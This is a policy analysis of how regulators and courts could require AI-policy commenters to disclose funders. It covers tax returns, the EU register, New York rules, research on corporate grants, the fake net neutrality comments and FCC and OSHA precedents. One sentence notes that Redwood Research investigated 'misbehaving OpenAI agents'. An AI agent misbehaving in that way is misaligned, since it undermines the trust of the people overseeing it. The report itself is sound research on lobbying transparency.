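Most large nonprofits file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone may inspect it. It lists the group's total revenue and spending, the pay of its top staff, its highest-paid contractors and the grants it makes to other organisations. Dayen used these returns to find that Chamber of Progress received $29.9 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023. The returns show that the group is well funded, but not who provided the money or why its revenue fell by more than two thirds.

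The names are missing because federal tax law keeps most of them from the public. Charities must list large contributors, generally those who give $5,000 or more in a year, on a schedule to Form 990, but the public copy omits the names. Under a 2020 Treasury regulation, trade associations and advocacy groups that are not charities no longer have to send the IRS the names, though they must keep them on file. AI Progress is such a group, so its return would not name Anthropic or Google as contributors, although its own comment named both as members.

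Returns also arrive too late to help an official. A group whose accounts follow the calendar year has until the following May to file and can extend the deadline to November. When Chamber of Progress wrote to OSTP in October 2025, its latest public return was for 2023. Its 2025 return could appear more than a year after the docket closed.

A better method is to search the funder's tax return, as The Trace did for the NRA and Everytown. The entry for each grant usually gives its amount and purpose. But companies' returns are confidential, so this method finds a foundation's grant to an AI safety group but not a developer's payment to a trade association. It can also miss wealthy individuals who give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation. The charity's return lists the grant but does not connect it to the donor.

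### The EU Transparency Register

The European Union collects more information and links it to comments. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run a joint Transparency Register under a 2021 agreement. Unlike the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the agreement treats contributing to a public consultation as a covered activity. Nobody has to register just to answer a consultation, but an organisation must register before it can meet a commissioner.

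Registrants disclose different information depending on whose interests they represent. Companies and trade associations estimate their annual spending on influencing EU policy and report the band it falls into. Associations also list their members, but not how much each one pays. Organisations that do not represent commercial interests report their total budget and their main types of funding. They must also name any contributor who gave more than both €10,000 and 10% of the budget, and state the amount.

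The register's disclosure rule covers general support, which neither Rule 37.6 nor the Lobbying Disclosure Act normally does. A digital rights group with a budget of €1 million would have to name a foundation that gave it €150,000, whatever the gift was for. A trade association of the same size would list a member that paid €150,000 in dues but would not have to publish the amount. The register therefore reveals more about the funding of industry's critics than about that of industry groups. Anyone copying it for AI submissions should apply the same threshold to both.

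The Commission takes consultation comments through a website called Have Your Say, which it used in spring 2025 to consult on its Apply AI strategy. An organisation can enter its register number on the form, and the site publishes the number with the comment, so an official or journalist can look up the organisation's entry. If Chamber of Progress had sent its letter through such a system, a reader could have found its members and the scale of its lobbying within a minute or two.

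The register still does not show who paid for a particular submission. Its figures are annual and self-reported, and a commenter that has not registered can leave the number out.

### New York's funder reports

Several US states require more disclosure than the federal government does. New York's rule covers organisations that lobby for themselves or hire lobbyists, if they spend more than $15,000 a year on lobbying the state and this is at least 3% of their total spending. They must name each source that gave more than $2,500 towards the lobbying and report the amount. The law has no general exemption for members, so a technology company that paid a trade group to lobby on the RAISE Act, New York's 2025 bill on the safety of advanced AI models, could not avoid disclosure just by joining the group.

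The 3% test favours large national organisations. A group that spent $8.6 million a year, the same as Chamber of Progress's revenue in 2023, would have to name its sources only if it spent at least $258,000 of that on lobbying New York. A local group with a budget of $300,000 would reach both thresholds soon after its lobbying passed $15,000. New York also exempts charities, including many think tanks and campaign groups, and can withhold a source's name if disclosure might lead to threats, harassment or reprisals.

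Like the federal Act, New York's law does not count on-the-record participation in an agency's public proceedings as lobbying. A group that only sent comments to a New York agency would therefore not have to file a funding report. The report is most useful for groups that both comment and lobby, because a reader can at least find out who finances the lobbying.

### Comparing the forums

The table compares the two systems with the federal sources and the rules for court briefs. It shows what each forum requires, but filers can always volunteer more.

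| Forum | Filer | Author | Earmarked money | General support | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court and appeals court briefs | Yes | Only whether a party's counsel wrote it | Whether a party paid, and names of outsiders who did | No | No |
| Federal trial court briefs | Yes | Depends on the court | Depends on the court | Usually no | Usually no |
| Comments on regulations.gov | Usually, but anonymous comments are possible | No | No | No | No |
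| Federal lobbying reports | Yes, if registered | No | Organisations that pay over $5,000 a quarter and take an active part | Only from some foreign funders | Only active ones, or a link to a list |
| Nonprofit tax returns | Yes | No | No | Total revenue, usually without donors' names | No |
| EU Transparency Register | Yes, if registered | No | Not separately | Large contributors to non-commercial groups | Yes |
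| New York lobbying reports | Yes, above the thresholds | No | Sources over $2,500 | Sources over $2,500, if the money funded lobbying | Only those who are such sources |

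## What is known about hidden money behind submissions

When the appellate rules committee removed its new-member clause in April 2026, one judge's reason was that nobody knew how large the problem was. Anyone who proposes a funding rule for AI submissions will face the same objection. There is good evidence that nonprofits' comments alongside companies tend to follow grants from those companies, and investigators have documented one case in which an industry paid for millions of comments. The evidence about AI is thinner, and much of it concerns money that a rule like 37.6 would not cover.

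Three kinds of money are worth distinguishing. Election spending helps candidates win office. Grants support the general work of organisations that file briefs and comments. The third kind pays someone to prepare or submit a particular brief or comment, and only this kind falls under Rule 37.6.

### Corporate grants and comments to regulators

The most thorough study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), used federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 to test whether nonprofits comment differently after a large company's foundation gives them money. It started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500, and used their foundations' public tax returns to identify which nonprofits received money and in which year. It then used software to pick out 981,232 comments on regulations.gov that seemed to come from organisations. This left 892 companies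 that had commented at least once, and 11,002 nonprofits that had both received a grant and commented.

In one example from Bertrand and colleagues, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve low-income and minority families' access to housing and credit. The next year both commented on a proposed rule that would have made lenders keep 5% of the risk on many mortgages, and both wanted wider exemptions. An official reading the comments would have seen that a bank and a housing advocate agreed, but not that the bank had given the advocate money. Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either of deception, and the institute had its own reason to object because it feared the rule would shut out families who could not afford a 20% down payment.

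Companies often fund groups they already agree with, so comparing funded and unfunded nonprofits would prove little. A drug company, for example, gives to health charities, and both comment on health rules. The researchers therefore compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself in other years. If the two are more likely to comment on the same rule just after a grant, a lasting affinity between them cannot explain the increase.

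The table gives the main results. A grant is recent if it was made in the year of the comment or the year before. A standard deviation measures how much the similarity scores usually vary.

| Outcome | Difference linked to a recent grant |
|---|---|
| Company and nonprofit comment on the same rule | 76% more likely, or 46% with the strictest controls |
| Similarity between their two comments | Higher by 6.1% of a standard deviation |
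| Similarity between the company's comment and the agency's discussion of the final rule | Higher by 16% of a standard deviation |
| How often that discussion names the company | 33% more often |

The first result is the strongest. Joint comments are rare, so the 76% increase means about 13 more a year for every 10,000 possible pairs. But regulators see them regularly. About 10% of the average company's comments were on rules where a recent grantee had also commented. On the most important rules, agencies received three comments from nonprofits with a financial tie to a commenting company for every five from companies. With the strictest controls, grants made the year after a comment showed no such link, which counts against the idea that companies were rewarding nonprofits for commenting.

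The evidence that grants change what nonprofits write is weaker. The researchers scored how closely the vocabulary of a nonprofit's comment matched that of a donor's, giving more weight to unusual words. The match increased only slightly after a grant, and the increase was statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Because two comments can share a vocabulary and still disagree, the researchers also compared how negative they were. They found no sign that grantees were opposing their donors, but the comments did not become more similar in tone either.

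The last two results concern the text an agency publishes with a final rule to explain how it dealt with the comments. That text was more similar to a company's comment when one of the company's recent grantees had also commented, even after the researchers controlled for the company's spending on lobbying the agency. The finding on names comes only from agencies that usually name commenters. Across all agencies, the effect was much smaller and not always statistically significant.

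Bertrand and colleagues compared comments with the agency's discussion because the legal text of a rule is too unlike a comment to compare. Their study supports the claim that a company gets more attention when its grantees also comment, but it does not show that the company gets a different rule. An agency can discuss a comment at length without changing the rule, and Love found that the binding text usually stayed the same when agencies cited comments.

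It also cannot show why the pattern exists. A nonprofit may change its position to please a donor, which the researchers call "comments for sale". Or a company may notice that a nonprofit already agrees with it on a coming rule, and give it money just then so that it can afford to comment. Every nonprofit would then be sincere, but the official would hear from an unrepresentative selection of them, because the ones that disagreed with the company had no such help. The researchers doubt that companies can time their grants precisely enough to do this, but they cannot rule it out.

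The main limitation for someone drafting a rule is that the data show the amount and broad category of each grant but not whether it paid for a comment. If most of the grants were general support, a regulator that copied Rule 37.6 exactly would learn about almost none of them. The study also left out direct gifts from companies and large gifts from executives, which the researchers could not trace, and it did not examine the private philanthropists who fund many of industry's critics.

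The total is also hard to estimate. Companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what they spent on lobbying the agencies in the study. That figure includes every grant to those nonprofits, whatever its purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) earlier estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 35% of federal lobbying spending. Most corporate giving is therefore probably charity, and a rule that treated every grant as suspicious would usually be wrong.

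### Cases where the documents survive

Leaks and investigations have directly revealed hidden funding behind some submissions, which the statistics can only suggest. Bertrand and colleagues collected a number of these cases. They show how hidden funding works, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because people investigate where they already suspect something.

Florida's state branch of the NAACP received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the branch sent the state's utility regulator comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The regulator cited them when it cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90%. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. A rule limited to earmarked money might have missed this, since the company could describe its gifts as general support. Asking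 who wrote the comments would have been more useful.

In Ohio, several groups that had received grants gave written testimony in favour of a bailout for the bankrupt utility FirstEnergy Solutions. Metadata showed that a lobbyist for the company had created all the documents. The authorship question in Rule 37.6 would not have covered the lobbyist, because he or she was not a party's lawyer.

A funder can also have influence without asking for anything. The coal company Peabody stopped its regular donations to the NAACP's St Louis branch after the branch criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch's president asked about the missing grant, the company replied that it gave money only to its friends. Other grantees could conclude that criticising coal would put their funding at risk and decide not to comment, which a disclosure rule for filings would not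 reveal.

### The net neutrality comments

The clearest case of payment for particular filings comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and it received more than 22 million comments. New York Attorney General Letitia James concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

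Broadband for America, a nonprofit funded by the broadband industry, paid $4.2 million for the campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents a comment. The comments used real people's names and details without their consent. According to Next TV's *Cos. Working for ISP-Backed Group Scammed Net Neutrality Docket*, the group claimed AT&T, Comcast, Charter, Cox and the main industry associations as members.

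The campaign's organisers knew that a large number of comments would be useful even though the number has no legal weight. One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that the chairman at the time, Ajit Pai, could then "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". The FCC repealed the rules that December in a party-line vote, so it would probably have done so without the comments.

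The fake comments came from firms that the industry paid. These firms collect people's details through online marketing and were supposed to get their consent. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one chain in which Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired a small advertising firm. The advertising firm said that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to send comments, but none had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names from stolen data posted online, and most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign.

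James found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law. She did find that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing firms, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million. They had worked on more than 100 other campaigns and helped to produce over a million comments to the FCC and two other federal agencies.

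The funding came to light through upload records and a long investigation. The FCC expected so many comments that it let organisers upload them in bulk, and the upload system incidentally recorded who had sent them. Jason Prechtel, a freelance journalist, was the first to get these records from the agency. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* then compared the commenters' email addresses with lists from known data breaches. In one batch of 1.9 million comments from Media Bridge, the second company in the chain, 94% of the addresses matched a single breach. Media Bridge denied any fraud and said that most Americans appear in breached data. Meanwhile, the Attorney General's office had subpoenaed more than a dozen organisations. It published its findings in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC had voted.

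Asking about funding on each comment would have achieved nothing, because the people named on the comments did not know about them. Asking whoever uploaded a batch would have been better, but Media Bridge could have answered truthfully by naming the consultancy that hired it. The industry's role would have stayed hidden unless the rule required Media Bridge to trace the money to its original source.

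The other large group of fake comments came from one person. *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that a 19-year-old submitted 7.7 million in favour of keeping net neutrality. No funding rule would have stopped these comments; an agency would need to check that commenters are real. The net neutrality docket is strong evidence that an industry will pay for comments and hide its role, but most of the fraud in it involved false identities rather than hidden funding.

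### Whether amicus briefs sway judges

Hidden payment for a court brief does more harm if briefs influence judges. This influence is difficult to measure because groups choose which cases to enter and a judge may borrow from a brief after deciding how to vote. In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, Collins, Corley and Hamner used plagiarism-detection software to find language that the Supreme Court's majority opinions share with amicus briefs. They found that the quality of a brief's argument was one of the main factors in how much the justices borrowed, and that its ideological position also mattered. To the extent that justices choose the best arguments, they lose little by not knowing who paid for them.

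There is also evidence that the identity of the filer matters. *Friends You Can Trust*, a study of the Supreme Court's terms from 1991 to 2002, tests whether a brief is more persuasive when its position is unexpected for the group behind it. Only unexpected positions were associated with the justices' votes, and the association seemed especially strong for justices who shared the group's general outlook.

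If that is right, a funder gains most by funding an unlikely ally. A judge learns nothing new when a technology association files a brief supporting a technology company, but the same argument from a civil rights group suggests that the company's position has merit beyond its own interests. A judge who did not know that the company funded the group would give its support too much weight.

Something like this may have happened when a New York judge struck down the city's limit on large sugary drinks. The judge cited amicus briefs from the local NAACP chapter and the Hispanic Federation, which argued that the limit would fall disproportionately on minorities. Bertrand and colleagues recount that both groups had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The citation does not prove that the briefs changed the result, and both groups may have believed what they wrote.

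Other researchers have studied the power of the groups that file. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013), in *Quality Over Quantity*, measured a group's power by its position in the network of interest groups, and argue that judges may respond to this as well as to the number of groups on each side. *The Influence of Business Groups as Amici on Judges*, McCall's student thesis on appeals court cases from 1997 to 2002, found that business groups, particularly those with large resources, accounted for most of the impact of amicus briefs. This does not show that judges favour money, because such groups can hire better lawyers and choose more promising cases. Both studies measure the influence of groups that sign briefs, whose names the judges already know, so they are only indirect evidence about undisclosed funders.

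### How readers react to a sponsor's name

Disclosure helps only if readers use it sensibly, and experiments suggest they may give it too much weight or too little. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied each trial's quality and stated funding. The doctors trusted a trial less if its summary disclosed industry funding, whether the trial was rigorous or poor. An official might likewise dismiss a sound estimate in a think tank's comment because an AI company had paid for it.

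Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can lead people to make worse judgments. They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised made some allowance for the conflict but not enough, and their estimates were worse than without disclosure.

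Results from doctors reading summaries and volunteers guessing at coins are only a rough guide to how judges and regulators would respond, since judges and regulators have staff, time and opposing submissions to compare. But both results suggest that disclosure can do harm, and that a funding statement is most useful alongside something the reader can check, such as the data behind an estimate.

Discounting every sponsored group would be a mistake for another reason. Bertrand and colleagues found statistically weak evidence that donations had less effect on whether research and policy organisations commented than on whether other nonprofits did. If the finding is correct, an official who distrusted all funded think tanks would be hardest on the groups whose decisions to comment depend least on donors.

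Companies expect their names to matter. Bertrand and colleagues cite a leaked email about funding outside advocates for the weedkiller Roundup, in which a Monsanto executive wrote that people would trust the information less if the company didn't stay out of sight. Disclosure also matters to a group's own supporters. When AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile, the gay rights group GLAAD and other recipients of AT&T Foundation grants wrote to the FCC in support without disclosing the grants. After the press reported the endorsement and the funding, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. A funding statement in the letter would have given GLAAD's supporters the chance to object earlier.

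### Election money in AI policy

The largest sums on record in AI policy went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total ahead of the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million. The money came from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from individuals such as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts, and to "dark money" groups, which do not name their donors.

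These donors do not all want the same policies, so a single total for the industry hides their disagreements. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, report that OpenAI employees who gave to election campaigns sided with Anthropic, their employer's direct competitor. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, describes the donors as a small group drowning out everyone else.

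The $180 million shows that AI companies and investors will spend heavily to influence policy, which makes it more plausible that they would also pay for comments, but it is not evidence of hidden money behind submissions. Election law governs this spending, and a funding statement on a brief or comment would not cover it unless the same money had also paid for the filing.

### Grants to groups that speak on AI

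Reporting on grants has concentrated on groups that warn about AI. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation, Crozier (2026) reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. Anthropic has asked for mandatory testing of powerful models, so an official would have reason to want to know about such a tie. But an ally's money is not necessarily the company's. An investor who expects to profit from Anthropic's success has a different interest from a philanthropist who shares its worries about safety, and a disclosure would have to be specific enough to distinguish them.

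Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the main sources of money for AI safety work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A grant that large could make a group dependent on one donor. The grant also appears to be general support, which Rule 37.6 does not cover. Coefficient Giving has also paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in federal departments and congressional committees, where they may read submissions instead of writing them, so no rule for filers would reveal this funding.

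Suspicion of these networks has spread to the political right. In May 2026, Humans First, a group critical of AI companies, organised a letter in which more than 60 supporters of President Trump asked him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that people from effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Coefficient Giving, were involved in the group's origins, so some Trump allies wondered whether it was a front for wealthy donors. It is reasonable to ask the group about this, but it remains a suspicion. Safety groups have also backed videos by social media influencers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, but a rule on filings would not apply to this kind of publicity.

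More money is on the way from Anthropic, an AI developer, and its co-founders. In October 2026 the company committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits as one possible use and promises that none of the shares will go to lobbying or political giving. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

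Anthropic's promise would not necessarily stop the money from funding submissions. A nonprofit could accept a grant from the fund and comment on a rule that affects Anthropic without anyone lobbying as the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines it. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity with a public tax return, so outsiders may learn about its grants only if Anthropic or the recipients disclose them.

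Repeating the *Hall of Mirrors* study on AI dockets would make industry's critics look more dependent on donors than its supporters, simply because the critics' donors leave more records. Tax returns show foundations' grants but not developers' direct payments. News reports that rely on the same tax returns have the same bias.

### Payment for a particular AI filing

None of the election spending or grants described above is known to have paid for a particular brief or comment. IFP, Carvão and colleagues, and Tran and colleagues studied who answered AI consultations, but they counted filers by type, which does not show who funded them.

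Opponents of a rule can fairly say that this does not show the practice is widespread. Supporters can reply that such payments are very hard to detect. In the net neutrality case, journalists had bulk-upload records and the Attorney General had subpoenas, and it still took about four years to establish who had paid. A single well-written comment from a think tank would leave no such records. The clues in AI filings are much fainter, such as the public affairs firm's name in the file that AI Progress sent to the government.

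The evidence is strong enough to justify asking AI filers who paid for and wrote a submission, since an honest filer can answer in a sentence, but not to justify making them publish all their donors. The best argument for requiring disclosure of more than earmarked money comes from *Hall of Mirrors*, where the grants that preceded comments may well have been general support. But the study can't show how many of the grants influenced anyone, and its data end in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

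## Earlier attempts to make commenters name their funders

Two federal agencies have tried to find out who pays for the material that commenters send them. The FCC, which regulates broadcasters and telecoms companies, began considering a compulsory rule in 2010 but apparently never voted on one. In 2013 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, asked commenters to disclose this information voluntarily. Members of Congress have since proposed making commenters at every agency disclose who funded the research they submit.

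### The FCC looks to the courts for a model

The FCC lets people argue their case privately to its commissioners and staff while a rule is pending, as long as they file a public notice of the meeting. Lawyers call such contacts "ex parte" because the other side is absent. The FCC began requiring the notices after a federal appeals court in 1977 criticised its undocumented meetings, but by 2010 it considered many of the notices too vague.

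The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2010) proposed fuller notices and also raised the problem that a filer "may represent the interests of other entities". The agency asked whether everyone who filed anything with it should have to submit a disclosure statement. It offered four models. Only the Supreme Court's Rule 37.6 dealt with payment for a particular filing. The Court's Rule 29.6 and Rule 26.1 of the federal appeals court in Washington dealt mainly with corporate ownership. The fourth model was the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The FCC acknowledged that a duty to disclose might discourage some groups from taking part.

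The agency already collected ownership details from broadcasters and many wireless companies, and it asked whether filers could refer to those records instead. That would save a phone company some paperwork, but a think tank holds no licence and has no such record to cite.

In February 2011 the FCC adopted the new rules on meetings, which required anyone who made a private oral presentation to file a notice listing everyone who attended. The agency had already concluded that some requirement to disclose hidden backers would serve the public interest if the burden was reasonable, but it postponed a decision. In *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011), it asked the public what the requirement should contain.

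The FCC asked whether the disclosure duty should apply only to private meetings or to every kind of filing, and whether to exempt some proceedings. It also asked whether trade associations should disclose as much as corporations, and whether nonprofits and grassroots groups that depend on contributions needed special provisions.

Other questions were whether an organisation should have to identify the source of a ready-made comment it had been asked to file under its own name, and whether a filer should have to identify anyone else who had paid for its comment. The first requirement would go well beyond Rule 37.6 and would have covered the Florida NAACP branch that copied a utility's lobbying materials.

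The FCC did not publish draft wording for a disclosure rule, so commenters responding to the idea could each have a different rule in mind.

### What companies and campaigners wanted

AT&T strongly opposed a disclosure statement, arguing that the burden would outweigh the benefits. ITTA, an association of telephone companies, thought filers already had good reason to identify themselves, since officials would take an unexplained presentation less seriously. Sprint and a committee of communications lawyers added that most filers already did so and that further information was easy to find online. These arguments are sound for a company that files in its own name but much weaker for a group with a hidden backer, because such a group may be more persuasive if officials do not know who funds it.

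Verizon supported disclosure but preferred the Washington appeals court's ownership rule, which a listed company could easily comply with. It suggested that a disclosure statement remain valid for a year unless the filer's ownership or membership changed materially.

Free Press, which campaigns on media and internet policy, replied in June 2010 that ownership disclosure rules would miss the filers it was worried about, "astroturf" groups that present themselves as independent voices for the public while an industry pays for their advocacy. Companies fund such groups but do not own shares in them, so an ownership statement would be blank. Free Press wanted filers to disclose all money meant to fund advocacy at the FCC, whether in comments or meetings. Experts would also have to disclose payment for any study they filed.

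Free Press's example rule was narrower and less even-handed. It would have required filers to name for-profit contributors that the FCC regulated or that had other business before it, if the gift exceeded a set amount or was for a specific proceeding. Free Press takes money from individuals and foundations but not from companies with a stake in its work, so the rule would have exposed its opponents' main funders but not its own. Under the same wording for AI policy, a think tank would have to name an AI developer that supported it, but a safety group would not have to name a foundation that provided most of its budget.

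Free Press also described an earlier FCC requirement that funders do the reporting. Large local telephone companies had to report donations, membership dues and payments for outside services above a certain amount. Pacific Bell's report for 1994 listed contributions to the Alliance for Public Technology and the Asian Business Association, both of which were still filing comments with the FCC in 2009 and 2010. The FCC later raised the reporting threshold from $10,000 to more than $50,000, after which the companies reported far fewer payments. A regulator can impose such a duty only on companies it already supervises, but small nonprofits have no paperwork to do.

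The trade associations' main concern was having to list their members. The National Association of Broadcasters accepted that filers should disclose their identities and interests, but argued that listing its thousands of member stations in every notice would be a burden and would tell readers little. In June 2011 it pointed out that the Washington court's rule exempted trade associations from listing members. Free Press largely agreed, because a business association openly speaks for businesses.

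A full list would indeed be of little use to someone reading a broadcasters' comment. But the FCC had also asked about payment for a particular filing, and an association could answer by naming the one or two members who had paid, if any had. The association did not discuss that option in its brief 2011 comments.

NTCA, which represents rural telephone companies, doubted that the FCC could demand comparable disclosure from such different filers. It wanted the agency to hold off on a rule until it had identified cases in which missing information had caused a problem, and to publish a list of best practices in the meantime. The broadcasters supported the list. State consumer advocates answered that the people who lobby the FCC, not the public, should bear the burden of identifying the real party in interest. They added that individuals should have lighter duties than organisations.

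NTCA's request for evidence was reasonable, and the FCC gave no example of a filer with a hidden funder. But the FCC had just rejected a similar argument about private meetings, that stricter notice rules were unnecessary because few people complained about violations. It replied that nobody could reliably detect violations when the rules did not require a notice of every meeting. Hidden funders are also hard to detect reliably when filers don't have to name them.

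### The estimate of paperwork

In May 2011 the FCC published an estimate that might look like the time needed to comply with a funder rule. *Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) predicted that 11,500 respondents would submit 34,500 responses a year, at 45 minutes each. That comes to 25,875 hours a year, or about two and a quarter hours per respondent.

The FCC's estimate of 25,875 hours covers all the work of preparing notices about private contacts with the agency, including summaries of what people said. The FCC gave no separate figure for naming a funder, which would presumably take most filers a small part of the 45 minutes. The estimate also leaves out people who only send written comments. If the FCC had extended the duty to them, the number of responses could have been far higher, although each might have taken only a minute. Neither critics nor supporters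 of such a rule should therefore cite the total as the time needed to disclose funders.

### The staff recommendation of 2014

The proposal then lay dormant until Tom Wheeler, the FCC's new chairman, asked the staff how the agency could work better. The resulting report, FCC (2014), contained more than 150 recommendations, most about matters such as backlogs and electronic filing. In one, the staff advised the agency's general counsel to draft an order on the real party in interest for the commissioners to consider.

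The staff explained that a group claiming to represent consumers "may actually represent industry, or may be influenced by industry contributions". Disclosure would help officials and the public judge the credibility of "factual and policy arguments" and give ordinary readers information that industry insiders often already had.

The staff recommended adopting the rules "as proposed" in 2011, but the FCC had mostly asked questions that year. They did not specify whether filers would have to disclose all their donors, only large ones, or only those who had paid for a filing. Multichannel News' *FCC Proposes Comment-Disclosure Regime* reported that think tanks, coalitions and public-interest groups would have to name their financial supporters. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that favours open internet rules, supported the idea but doubted that the FCC wanted every group to list its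 funding sources in every filing.

Opponents assumed the broadest version of the idea. On 31 March 2014, 26 organisations and two individuals, most of them free-market or conservative, wrote to the FCC to object to a proposal to make groups provide "donor lists and contribution amounts" with their comments (letter published by R Street, 2014). The staff had mentioned neither, but without draft wording they could not easily show that the signatories were wrong.

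The signatories also argued that nobody had shown the existing rules to be inadequate, and that donors would face harassment. As evidence of harassment they cited SLAPP suits, which are lawsuits meant to silence a critic. These suits show that people who speak out can face retaliation, but they usually target the speaker, whose name is already public, so they do not show how much extra risk a funder would face.

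One signatory, the Institute for Policy Innovation, was among the groups that Free Press had accused in 2010 of taking industry money and supporting the industry's positions. That does not refute anything in the letter, and dismissing its arguments for that reason would be the mistake the signatories were warning about.

### Should officials judge only the merits?

The signatories mainly argued that officials should evaluate facts and opinions on their merit, whatever the motives behind them. They wrote that judging a comment by its sender is an ad hominem attack. The president of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, similarly complained that the FCC would care about an author's motives and not about the quality of the work.

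As with court briefs, the argument is right about legal reasoning. Suppose a cable company secretly pays a law professor to argue that Congress never gave the FCC power to adopt a certain rule. The agency's lawyers can check the professor's reasoning themselves. If the professor is right and the FCC ignores the point because of who paid for it, the agency may lose in court.

Data are different, because officials often cannot check them from the comment alone. Suppose the company pays for an estimate that the rule would cost the industry $2 billion. The estimate may depend on confidential figures, or the company may have commissioned three estimates and submitted only the highest, without mentioning the others. Knowing that the company paid for the estimate would give officials a reason to ask for the underlying figures and any omitted results, though it would not prove the estimate wrong.

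If the commenter publishes the data and the method, the funder's name matters less. Officials may give the name too much weight, as the doctors in the drug-trial experiment did, but that doesn't justify keeping the funding secret when the data are unavailable.

The argument is weakest when a group claims to represent the public. If a group tells the FCC that rural customers oppose a rule, the official needs to know whether it speaks for those customers, and its funding is part of the evidence. The signatories relied on this kind of evidence themselves. A long list of organisations at the end of a letter adds nothing to its reasoning, but it suggests to the agency that opposition is broad. An official who gives weight to that breadth can fairly ask whether the organisations are independent of one another.

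Taken literally, the argument would also count against requiring filers to identify themselves. Since 2011 the FCC had required the names of everyone present at a private meeting, and the signatories did not object to that. The disagreement is therefore about how much officials need to know about a speaker. A rule could require filers to disclose funding for research, cost estimates and claims to speak for a group, but not for purely legal arguments. Most comments mix legal arguments with the other material, so a single question about who paid for the filing would be easier to administer.

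### How the FCC proposal ended

The FCC appears to have neither adopted the rule nor formally rejected it. Early in 2015 the FCC published a long list of highlights from the first year of its reforms, which did not mention the disclosure rule. Marcus Spectrum's *Maybe This ex parte Kerfuffle Will Lead to Real Reform*, a blog post by someone who had commented in the 2010 proceeding, describes the 2011 changes as the last update to the rules on private contacts.

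The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Termination of Certain Proceedings* (2025) listed 2,057 inactive proceedings that the agency might close. The list included docket 14-25, where the coalition had sent its letter, but not docket 10-43, where the FCC had asked about disclosure. That December the agency closed 2,048 proceedings, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Ends 2,000 Dormant Dockets, Keeps Radio Reforms in Play*. The docket containing the objections to the 2014 report is therefore probably closed, while the disclosure proceeding may still be formally open, almost 16 years after the FCC asked its questions.

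The FCC gave no public reason for letting the proposal lapse, so it is unclear whether the coalition's letter influenced it. The agency went three years without proposing the text of a rule. If it had proposed in 2011 that filers name anyone who paid for or wrote a particular comment, opponents would have found it harder to describe the plan as a demand for donor lists. When the fake net neutrality comments arrived in 2017, the agency still had no rule requiring the organisers to disclose who was paying.

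### OSHA's voluntary request

OSHA made a narrower request in September 2013, when it proposed stricter limits on silica dust, which workers breathe in when they cut stone or concrete and which can cause lung disease and cancer. Much of the dispute was about studies of how much dust is dangerous. OSHA asked people who submitted research to disclose who had funded it, if they knew. It also asked whether any party the rule might affect had reviewed the findings beforehand, and whether the researchers had financial ties to such parties, such as consulting or work as expert witnesses.

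OSHA's request was voluntary, and the agency promised to consider everything it received. The request applied equally to studies funded by trade unions and those funded by mining companies.

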